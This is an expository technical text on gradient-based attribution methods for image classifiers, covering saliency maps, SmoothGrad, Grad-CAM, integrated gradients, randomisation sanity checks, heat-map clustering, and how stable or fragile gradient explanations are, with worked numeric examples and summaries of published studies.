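Robust models often have perceptually aligned pixel gradients, meaning that a person can recognise the object in them. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet and Caltech-256. The robust networks' gradient maps were sparser and followed the outlines of objects, while the ordinary networks' maps were noisy. Most of the published maps average the gradient over 100 noisy copies of the image, but Zhang and Zhu say that plain gradients led to the same conclusion.

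They suspected that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. To test this, they used style transfer, which repaints a photograph with the textures of another picture but keeps the outlines. They measured each network's accuracy on repainted versions of the test images it had classified correctly. As a control, they trained an ordinary network less thoroughly, so its accuracy was closer to that of the robust ones.

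| Training | Caltech-256 | Caltech-256, repainted | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, repainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.32% | 16.83% | 72.02% | 7.25% |
| Ordinary, underfitted | 69.04% | 9.75% | 60.35% | 7.16% |
| Adversarial, moderate | 74.12% | 22.53% | 64.24% | 21.05% |
| Adversarial, strong | 66.41% | 19.75% | 54.42% | 18.81% |

The robust networks did better on the repainted images even though they did worse on the originals. The underfitted network did no better than the ordinary one, so lower accuracy alone doesn't make a network rely on shape. These results support the idea that the outlines in the gradients reflect what robust networks use. But all the networks lost most of their accuracy on repainted images, so even the robust ones depend heavily on texture or on other details that style transfer changes. The robust networks' lower accuracy on the originals also fits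 the claim by Tsipras and colleagues (2018) that robustness may be at odds with accuracy.

Part of the explanation follows from the training objective. Adversarial training minimises the loss $L$ at the worst nearby image. For small changes,

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_* ,$$

where the last norm depends on how one measures the size of $\delta$. If the limit is on the total squared change, the penalty is the ordinary length of the gradient. If every pixel may change by up to $\varepsilon$, it is the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which encourages many zeros. Either way, a nonzero gradient at an irrelevant pixel increases the penalty without improving the predictions, so training tends to remove it. This fits the results of Srinivas and Fleuret, whose direct penalty on gradient length gave the most recognisable images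 of all their training methods.

The simplified data of Shah and colleagues show why robustness can also stop feature leakage. In a ten-pixel example, every pixel is zero except one of the first five, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The sum of the first five pixels classifies every image correctly, and its gradient is 1 at all five. But if the signal is 1, lowering each of the five by slightly more than 0.2 reverses the prediction. To classify every image correctly despite changes of up to $\varepsilon$ in each pixel, any linear classifier would need each of the five weights to exceed $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights, which is impossible once $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.2.

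A network with a hidden layer can do better by ignoring small values. Let it add up only the part of each pixel that lies above 0.5 or below −0.5:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big[\max(0,\,x_i - 0.5) - \max(0,\,-x_i - 0.5)\big].$$

This withstands any change smaller than 0.5 per pixel. Its gradient is 1 at the pixel with the signal and zero everywhere else, because small changes to the other pixels have no effect. Shah and colleagues trained a network on these data to withstand changes of 0.35, more than any linear classifier can withstand, and its gradients highlighted only the signal. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves a related result for a two-layer convolutional network and another kind of structured data. Ordinary training mainly learns features that small changes can disrupt, while adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens more robust ones.

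None of this requires the robust network to be a good model of images in general. That may help explain why, in the comparison by Srinivas and colleagues, the gradients most resembled those of a diffusion model at intermediate robustness. Very strong adversarial training also removes sensitivity to real but faint features.

A gradient can locate the informative pixel without identifying the class. In the example, the gradient of $f$ at the signal is 1 whether the signal is 1 or −1. The top class's score is $f$ for one class and $-f$ for the other, so the sign of its gradient does identify the class, but only because the prediction determined which score to differentiate.

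Photographs may be different, since a dog's outline in the gradient is recognisable whichever logit one differentiates. One could test this by differentiating the same logit for every image, as in the control proposed for the clustering experiment, and checking whether each pixel gradient's nearest neighbours show the same kind of object. One would also need to run the same search on the logits and on the images themselves, since a gradient that traces an object's outline may be no better than either for finding similar objects.

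## Saliency maps and integrated gradients

Researchers rarely explain a prediction with the raw gradient. The earliest saliency maps discard its sign, and later methods multiply it by the image or average it over many versions of the image. Each step changes how much information the resulting vector contains about the class and the particular image.

### Saliency maps

Simonyan and colleagues begin with the linear classifier, where the size of a weight shows how strongly the score responds to a pixel. For a deep network they use the pixel gradient of the top class's logit in place of the weights. A colour image has three derivatives at each pixel, one per colour channel, and their saliency map keeps only the largest absolute value:

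$$M_{ij} = \max_k \left| \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_{ijk}} \right| .$$

If the derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.5, −2 and 0.1, the pixel's saliency is 2. The map doesn't record that green had the largest effect, or that less green would raise the score. In the two-pixel edge detector, the gradients (2, −2) and (−2, 2) both become the saliency map (2, 2), so images A and B can't be distinguished by their saliency maps.

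Simonyan and colleagues entered their saliency maps in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, which required a box around the object. They modelled the object's colours from the most salient 5% of pixels and the background's from the least salient 30%, then used the two models to separate object from background. With five guesses per image, their error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner. Their network was trained only on class labels, not boxes, so its gradients contain some information about where the object is.

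Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) explain in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the sign of the derivatives depends on the images. MNIST digits are always white on black, so a positive derivative means that brightening that pixel would favour the class. In photographs, a bright ball on a dark background has positive derivatives, but a dark ball on a bright background has negative ones. They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels tend to have far larger derivatives than the rest and can make the map look almost entirely black.

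### Gradient times input

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes a simple way to sharpen the maps, which is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel. The products give a first-order estimate of how much the score depends on the pixels having their actual values instead of zero. In a linear classifier the estimate is exact. The two "dog" images from the first section show the effect:

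| Pixels | Gradient of the "dog" logit | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|
| 56, 231, 24, 2 | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 84, 300.3, 50.4, 0 |
| 200, 10, 90, 50 | 1.5, 1.3, 2.1, 0.0 | 300, 13, 189, 0 |

The products add up to 434.7 for the first image and 502 for the second, and adding the bias of 3.2 gives the logits, 437.9 and 505.2. The gradient is largest at the third pixel in both images, but the largest contribution to the score comes from the second pixel in the first image and the first pixel in the second image. The cosine similarity between the two gradients is 1, but between the two vectors of products it is 0.34, because the multiplication puts information about the image into the vector.

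Multiplying the gradient by the input also adds some unwanted features of the image to the map. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black pixel, stored as zero, can never appear in the map, so the method would never highlight a black ball on a white background. An edge in the photograph can also produce an edge in the map where the gradient has none.

### SmoothGrad

Raw gradient maps of photographs look noisy, and Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the derivatives fluctuate over very short distances. They moved from one image to another that looked identical to a person, and the derivatives at a single pixel changed sharply on the way. A network made of small linear regions can behave like this. Their method, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the image with random noise added:

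$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{n} \nabla_x z_c(x + g_m), \qquad g_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so the averaged gradient estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the score. Averaging keeps directions that nearby images share and suppresses those specific to one region. It doesn't change the gradient of a linear classifier. Taking absolute values before averaging can give a different result from taking them afterward. If a pixel's derivative is 3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, the average is 0, but the average of the absolute values is 3.

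Noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked best, and using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and found the maps more coherent than plain gradients, but they judged this by eye. Zhou, Booth and colleagues object in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) that nobody knows whether a correct map should be smooth. If a network depends on scattered pixels, SmoothGrad could hide this.

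### Grad-CAM's heat map

Grad-CAM multiplies the channel weights by the last feature map and sums over the channels, which leaves one number per position:

$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_{ck} F_{kij}\Big).$$

Suppose the last feature map has two channels and two positions, left and right, and the top class has weights (2, −1) and no bias. In one image, the first channel is 3 on the left, the second channel is 1 on the right, and all other values are zero. Ignoring a constant factor that rescaling removes, the weighted sums are 6 on the left and −1 on the right, which become 6 and 0 after the ReLU. The mirror image gives 0 and 6. The two images have the same channel weights, pooled features (1.5, 0.5) and logit (2.5), but their maps have a cosine similarity of 0.

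Before the ReLU, the map's average is the logit, (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5. In a network that ends in average pooling and a linear layer, Grad-CAM therefore divides the logit exactly among the positions, apart from the bias. The sum over channels discards information about which features the network found at each position, so an ear and a paw can have the same value. The ReLU discards evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that negative positions probably belong to other classes, and found localisation was worse without the ReLU.

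The Grad-CAM paper also compared its map with gradient saliency for locating objects. With VGG-16 and one guess per image, the error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 61.12% for the saliency map of Simonyan and colleagues. Both figures count as errors the 30.38% of images that the network misclassified, so the difference among correctly classified images is larger than 4.61 percentage points.

### Integrated gradients

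The methods so far use the gradient at the image or very close to it. If the score has levelled off there, a pixel can matter a great deal and still have a derivative near zero. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) scaled 30 ImageNet photographs from black to full brightness and tracked the probability of the top class in a GoogLeNet. For most, the probability had levelled off by 20% of full brightness. The logit levelled off as well, so the softmax was not the only cause.

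In another of their examples, a photograph of a reflex camera, most of the large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out those areas, the probability of "reflex camera" rose slightly, from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

Their remedy, which they develop further in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), is to average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $x'$, usually black, to the actual image $x$. If $f$ is the score of the chosen class, the integrated gradient of pixel $i$ is

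$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

Their example with one input is $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is the gradient times the input, although the score is 1 higher than at $x = 0$. With 0 as the baseline, the line passes through the points $2\alpha$. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the integral is 1/2 and the attribution is (2 − 0) × 1/2 = 1.

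The attribution equals $f(2) - f(0)$, and this holds generally. By the chain rule, the derivatives multiplied by $x_i - x'_i$ and summed over all pixels give the rate at which the score changes along the line. Integrating this rate gives the total change, so

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x') .$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. In a ReLU network, the line crosses a series of linear regions, each with its own gradient. The integral is the average of these gradients, weighted by the share of the line in each region. In practice, one adds up the gradients at 20 to 300 points on the line and checks that the attributions sum to roughly the required total.

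At every point along the line, Sundararajan and colleagues use the class that scores highest for the full image, even though a darkened version of that image may have a different top class.

"Gradients of Counterfactuals" (2016) tested integrated gradients on 150 photographs by blacking out the 5,000 pixels with the highest attributions, about 10% of each image. This lowered the top class's score more than blacking out pixels chosen by the plain gradient. The paper warns that the altered images look unnatural, which could lower the score by itself. In "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan wrote that they could think of no experiment that would separate this effect from a fault in the attribution method. They defended integrated gradients mainly by the axioms it satisfies.

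### The choice of baseline and path

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how the method divides it among the pixels. In a linear classifier, the integrated gradient is $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$. For the first "dog" image and a black baseline, this equals gradient times input, and the values are 84, 300.3, 50.4 and 0. With a white baseline of 255, they are −298.5, −31.2, −485.1 and 0. The second pixel has the largest attribution with the black baseline and the smallest nonzero attribution in magnitude with the white one, because its value of 231 is far from black and close to white.

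Both answers are correct, but the black baseline gives the effect of making pixels brighter than black, while the white baseline gives the effect of making them darker than white. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content. Qi, Khorram and Li (2019), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, used a grey baseline and found many false positives at very dark and very bright pixels, where the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is large. One can also average over random baselines. The attributions then add up to the score minus the average score of the baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) shows.

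The attributions also depend on the choice of a straight line as the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). On the straight line $x_1$ is always smaller, so it receives the whole attribution of 1. Raising $x_1$ to 1 first and then $x_2$ to 3 gives $x_2$ the whole attribution, because the score changes only during the second step. Averaging over the two possible orders gives each input 1/2, which is the Shapley value from game theory. All three results satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that the choice between their result and the Shapley value is "somewhat subjective".

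They argue against raising the inputs one at a time, saying that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Other researchers later found counterexamples to their uniqueness claims, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) provides replacements with different sets of axioms. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line and notes that other paths keep all the original properties except possibly this equal treatment. I think the axioms are useful for ruling out methods, but we can't use them to judge whether a particular map is a good explanation, since methods that satisfy nearly all of them can disagree completely.

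### Grouping images and explaining one image

An integrated gradient describes one image, whatever the baseline and path. Its values add up to the change in that image's score from the baseline, and the factor $x - x'$ is different for every image. A class template, such as a linear classifier's weight row, is used for all images of the class. If two photographs show the same dog on opposite sides of the frame, their attributions should be in different places.

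A small linear classifier shows that a vector can be good at grouping images and bad at explaining them, or the reverse. Its three inputs measure how strongly the image shows the shape of a horse, whether it has a copyright tag in the corner, and how strongly it shows the shape of a car. The weights are (2, 2, 0) for "horse" and (0, 0, 3) for "car", and the baseline is zero.

| Image | Measurements | Logits (horse, car) | Gradient of the top logit | Integrated gradients |
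|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse, no tag | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0 | (2, 2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) |
| Blurred horse, tag | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0 | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| Car, tag | 0, 1, 0.5 | 2, 1.5 | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The gradient groups the images perfectly by predicted class, but it gives the shape and the tag equal weight in all of them, so it does not show that the first prediction came from the shape and the second from the tag. The integrated gradients do show this, and they also show that the tag caused the classifier's error on the third image. However, they represent the class poorly, because the two horses have a cosine similarity of 0, while the blurred horse and the car have a cosine similarity of 1.

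Likewise, the low similarity of the Grad-CAM maps in the clustering experiment is a defect only if one wants to use the maps to recognise the class.

### Randomisation checks

If a map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from last to first, and compared the maps before and after each step. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. They used an Inception v3 for ImageNet and smaller networks for digits and clothing.

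Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave nearly the same maps for trained and random weights.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, and the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high when they compared absolute values. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

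This happens because both methods multiply by the image. They give zero where a digit's background is black, whatever the weights are. Elsewhere, a random gradient multiplied by the image still looks like a noisy copy of the image. The trained weights mainly affect the signs, so someone who looks at absolute values can mistake a copy of the image for an explanation.

A map can pass the check without containing any information about the image. Adebayo and colleagues note that the gradient of a linear classifier passes because it is the weight vector, which randomisation changes completely. This gradient is the same for every image in a class. The check thus favours the gradient over integrated gradients, even though only integrated gradients would distinguish the two kinds of horse picture in the table above.

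Random weights can also produce maps that look meaningful. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. Away from the border, its gradient at a pixel depends only on which units are active in the surrounding 3 by 3 square. The pattern of active units is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so the gradient map shows outlines even when the filter is untrained.

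One of two replies published in 2021, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the first check and also found that methods that leave the backward pass unmodified are sensitive to the weights. For integrated gradients with an Inception network, the rank correlation fell to nearly zero as soon as the last layer was randomized. The paper suggests that random weights may also make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, some of the change in the maps would be noise, and a low correlation would be weaker evidence that the original map was informative.

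*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. It uses pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trains one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both produced different maps for a random network. This evidence gives no reason to prefer either method. I think the two-object version is the fairer test, because almost any map of a single object on an empty background will highlight the object.

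*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) later applied the first check to HiT, a vision transformer designed to give explanations patch by patch. Randomising its layers changed the maps considerably, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. However, the result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. Since these are HiT's own maps and not gradients, the result also does not establish how gradient maps behave in ordinary transformers.

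### A test with a known answer

Checking whether a map highlights what a network used requires knowing what the network used. Zhou, Booth and colleagues made sure they knew this by modifying a dataset of bird photographs. They took pairs of easily confused species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the bird itself no longer predicted the label. Then they altered part of every image that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring an area. A network that does well on new images must be using the alteration.

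They trained 100 ResNet-34s in this way, and 70 of them classified more than 95% of the test images correctly. In these networks, nearly all of the attribution should fall on the area that the alteration can affect. They tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, and none achieved this consistently. LIME and SHAP differ from the other three in that they change parts of the image and observe the prediction. SHAP did best. When the relevant area covered 40% of the image, that area received an average of 69% of SHAP's attribution, compared with the 40% expected from a random map.

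A large gradient outside the watermark can be calculated correctly, since the BlockMNIST experiments showed that a network can respond to small changes in parts of an image that it doesn't need to classify that image. The map is still misleading if a doctor or engineer reads it as a list of the evidence, as people commonly do.

### Clustering heat maps

One can treat each map as a vector and look for groups, rather than checking maps one at a time. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) did this in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* for classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues. Lapuschkin and colleagues made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients. Like integrated gradients, this method divides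 a score among the pixels.

Their procedure, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), computes a heat map for each image of a class and links similar maps in a graph. The eigenvalues of a matrix derived from the graph indicate how many nearly separate groups it contains, and a person then looks at each group. For the class "horse" and an older kind of classifier that is not a neural network, they found four:

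- maps that highlight a horse and its rider
- maps that highlight a source tag in portrait-format pictures
- maps that highlight a source tag in landscape-format pictures
- maps that highlight wooden hurdles and other riding equipment.

About a fifth of the horse pictures contained a source tag. Removing the tag made the classifier much less likely to predict "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

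All of these maps explain the score of the same class, so the choice of class cannot have produced the groups. The result is therefore a better example of maps carrying information about the images than the clusters of top-class gradients are. However, the tags and hurdles are visible in the photographs, and clustering the photographs or their features might have found some of the same groups. The clusters helped identify the tag as something to test, but the evidence that the classifier relied on it comes from removing and adding it.

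Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to a neural network fine-tuned on the same photographs. They had inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing anything odd about aeroplanes, but SpRAy's clusters revealed a group of aeroplane pictures in which the network used the padding, a border added to make the pictures square. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and filling it differently strongly affected the network's output.

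Each class needs its own analysis, so a dataset with many classes produces many clusters to inspect. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) adds a score for how well separated each class's clusters are, which helps people decide which classes to examine first.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. They wanted to correct networks that rely on a misleading cue. Most of the correction methods require labels showing which training images contain the cue, so the two researchers ran these methods once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy. The datasets were small, and the cue matched the class in nearly every image, leaving very few exceptions to learn from. SpRAy struggled with such rare groups and with complex features, but Delzer and Bender know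 of no broadly suitable alternative except labelling by hand.

The difficulty probably arises partly because SpRAy compares heat maps position by position. In the horse pictures, the same source tag formed two clusters, one for each picture format. A cue that can appear anywhere in the frame would give maps with even less overlap, like the two mirror images in the Grad-CAM example.

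## Stability of gradients, logits and features

A representation is stable if it stays nearly the same when something irrelevant changes. Researchers use the word for three different comparisons:

- Two images of the same class, in one network. The clustering experiment measured this with average cosine similarities.
- An image and a slightly altered copy of it, in one network. Most research on fragile explanations measures this.
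- The same image in two networks that differ only in the random choices made during training.

A vector can be stable in one of these comparisons and not in another. For example, the gradient of a ResNet's top logit with respect to its last feature map depends only on the predicted class's weight row, so in a trained network it changes only when the predicted class does. But retraining the network from a different random initialization can give the same class a completely different weight row, and therefore a different gradient.

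### How fast logits and gradients change

For a small change $\delta$ to the image and a smooth score,

$$z_c(x+\delta) - z_c(x) \approx \nabla z_c(x)\cdot\delta, \qquad \nabla z_c(x+\delta) - \nabla z_c(x) \approx H_c(x)\,\delta,$$

where $H_c$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The length of the gradient limits how fast the logit can change, and the curvature of the score determines how fast the gradient changes. A linear classifier with large weights has sensitive logits and a gradient that never changes. A score that is nearly flat but full of small bends has steady logits and an unsteady gradient.

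In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero inside each linear region, so the gradient changes only at the boundaries. The logits and pooled features are continuous there, but the gradient can jump.

For example, let $x$ be the brightness of one pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the score be the distance from $x$ to the nearest multiple of 0.02. This score is a triangular wave with height 0.01 and slope 1 or −1, which a network can produce with a hundred ReLUs.

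| Brightness | Score | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.505 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0.512 | 0.008 | −1 |

The brightness has changed by less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The score has changed by 0.003, and it can never change by more than 0.01, but the gradient now points in the opposite direction.

Gradients of the top class can also jump for another reason. The top score is the largest of the logits, which is continuous, but its gradient switches from one class's gradient to another's where two logits tie. If class 1 leads class 2, the distance to the tie is roughly

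$$\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\|\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2\|}.$$

In the earlier three-image example, image B's pooled features are 0.14 away from a tie between the top two classes. The gradient with respect to a ResNet's pooled features can jump only at such a tie, where the top class changes. Pixel gradients can also jump while the top class stays the same, so an experiment on them should report whether it changed.

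### The size of the linear regions

Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, measured how far an image can move before its gradient can jump. Let $u_j$ be the input to hidden unit $j$. Inside a linear region, $u_j$ is a linear function of the pixels, so the image's distance from the boundary where $u_j$ reaches zero is $|u_j|/\|\nabla_x u_j\|$. The image's margin is the smallest of these distances over all units.

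Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer, fully connected network on MNIST. Each of the 10,000 test images was in a different region, and the median margin was only 0.0006. They then trained networks with a penalty that shortens the gradient of each hidden unit and keeps the unit's input away from zero.

| Training | Accuracy | Regions among 10,000 images | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 |
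| With penalty | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 |
| With stronger penalty | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 |

The margin was 15 times as large with the same accuracy, which suggests that the tiny regions aren't necessary for recognising digits. But in the network with the stronger penalty, some regions contained similar-looking digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7.

The gradient may hardly change when one unit out of thousands switches, so a small margin doesn't prove that the gradient is unstable. Lee and colleagues therefore measured the change in the gradient itself on larger photographs from Caltech-256. They used an 18-layer ResNet and summed the absolute differences between an image's pixel gradient and that of a nearby image. The penalty lowered the median sum from 777 to 732 for random nearby images, and from 1,118 to 1,047 for the nearby images they found that changed the gradient most.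 These reductions of about 6% are small compared with the effect on MNIST, and shorter gradients could explain them even if the gradient's direction became no more stable.

For this comparison Lee and colleagues differentiated the logit of the true class. They considered the predicted class unsuitable for comparing models, presumably because two networks can predict different classes for the same image.

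Cong, Chu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs*, propose explanations that are identical throughout any region where the model is a single linear classifier. For class $c$, they average the differences between its gradient and every other class's gradient, all taken from that classifier. They note that an image can be arbitrarily close to a region's boundary, so no fixed size of change is guaranteed to keep every image in its region.

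### Gradients that resemble noise

Gradients change more erratically with the input in deeper networks, at least before training. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017) built networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 ReLUs in each layer. They plotted the gradient at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, so neighbouring points had similar values. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

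Their explanation counts paths through the network. A gradient is a sum over all paths from the input to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided every unit on it is active. With random weights the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is the number of paths active for both, divided by the number active for one. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Each layer then multiplies the correlation by $\tfrac14 / \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$, and $L$ layers leave

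$$\frac{1}{2^L}.$$

After 10 layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow the decay because they add paths that bypass a layer and are always active. With them, the correlation after $L$ layers is $(3/4)^L$, or 0.056 after 10 layers. Adding batch normalisation slows the decay further, to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales down the layers' contribution relative to the skip connection. For 100 layers, the calculated correlation is 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$.

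These results concern different inputs and assume that a quarter of the units are active for both, so the two activation patterns agree no more than they would by chance. An image and a slightly altered copy share far more active units, but even a small disagreement in each layer adds up in a deep network. By the same count, if 99% of the units active for one are also active for the other in each layer, the correlation after 50 layers without skip connections is $0.99^{50}$, or about 0.6.

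Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The gradients for a batch of 256 images had visible structure in two-layer networks, and a 50-layer network kept this structure only if it had skip connections. Their theory covers untrained networks, and they expect training to reduce the shattering. The theory gives a reason to expect noisy pixel gradients in deep networks, but it doesn't predict how similar the gradients for two images of dogs will be in a trained ResNet.

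### Changing the map but not the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how slightly altering an image changes its attribution maps. They used 512 images that SqueezeNet, a compact ImageNet classifier, classified correctly. They computed maps before and after each alteration using the absolute pixel gradient of the predicted class's logit, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline image.

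As a baseline, Ghorbani and colleagues randomly moved every pixel value up or down by 8, presumably on a scale from 0 to 255. The predicted labels stayed the same, but for all three methods, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most salient pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overlap expected by chance is roughly 2% for a map with 50,000 positions, so the maps still had something in common. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that the random changes altered local pockets of the maps but did not substantially alter their overall shape. A blurred map might therefore be a much more stable representation than the overlap in top pixels suggests.

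Deliberate changes altered the maps far more. Ghorbani and colleagues changed each image in up to 300 small steps to make its map as different as possible, then kept the version with the most different map that still had the original label. For a photograph of a truck, they moved the salient area to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients were the hardest to alter, which makes sense because they average over many regions.

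Ghorbani and colleagues explain this fragility partly by the number of pixels, using a score of the form $g(w \cdot x)$, where $g$ is nonlinear. Changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$, in the direction of its weight's sign, moves $w \cdot x$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,000 equal weights and a weight vector of length 1, a change of 0.001 per pixel moves $w \cdot x$ by 0.39, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one. But in this example the change multiplies every entry of the gradient by the same factor, so the map is the same once they normalise it. Changing the pattern in a map requires a network in which different hidden units depend on different combinations of pixels.

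In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019), the researchers chose what the new map should look like. They took two images, such as a dog and a cat, and altered the dog until its map resembled the cat's. If $e(x)$ is the map, $e^*$ the target and $f(x)$ the network's output, they minimised

$$\|e(x') - e^*\|^2 + \gamma\,\|f(x') - f(x)\|^2$$

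over altered images $x'$, where $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output must stay the same. Because a ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere, they replaced the ReLUs with a smooth approximation while searching, then checked the result in the original network.

This worked for six attribution methods on a VGG-16, with 100 images for each. No predicted class changed, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. That figure appears to refer to the probabilities, which, if the network is confident, can stay almost constant while the logits change. For other networks, including a ResNet-18, Dombrowski and colleagues kept the logits approximately constant and got comparable results.

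These results show that a pixel gradient used as a representation can differ greatly between two images that look the same and have the same output, so the differences need not reflect anything a person would call content. An adversary could probably alter a picture of a dog so that its gradient map is closest to a cat's. However, most users of image representations face ordinary noise rather than an adversary, so the experiment with random changes is more relevant to them. Both studies compare the maps with the network's output, so the pooled features could have changed more than the output did, since different features can produce the same logits.

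Ghorbani and colleagues add that each gradient map correctly describes the network at its own image. The maps differ because the network itself responds so differently to two nearly identical images.

Dombrowski and colleagues relate the effect to geometry. The images with a given top logit form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If one moves along the surface, the logit stays constant and the gradient turns only where the surface bends. On a circle of radius 0.01, for instance, moving a distance of 0.01 turns the perpendicular direction by about 57 degrees. They prove that the change in the gradient's direction $n$ between two points $p$ and $q$ is at most

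$$\|n(p)-n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature nearby and $d$ is the distance along the surface. For ReLU networks this bound gives no protection, because the surface has sharp corners.

### Measures of relative stability

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argue that an explanation should change if the network starts to work differently, even if the image hardly changes. In a toy example, they moved points slightly without changing the predicted class, but the hidden representations of some of them came to resemble those of the other class. They propose three measures. Each divides the relative change in the explanation $e$ by a different quantity and takes the largest value over nearby inputs $x'$ with the same predicted class:

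$$\text{input: } \frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\left\|\frac{x - x'}{x}\right\|}, \qquad \text{representation: } \frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\left\|\frac{h_x - h_{x'}}{h_x}\right\|}, \qquad \text{output: } \frac{\left\|\frac{e_x - e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\|z_x - z_{x'}\|}.$$

Here $h$ is a hidden representation and $z$ is the vector of logits. The division inside each norm is elementwise, and a small minimum keeps the denominators from being zero. Higher values mean less stability.

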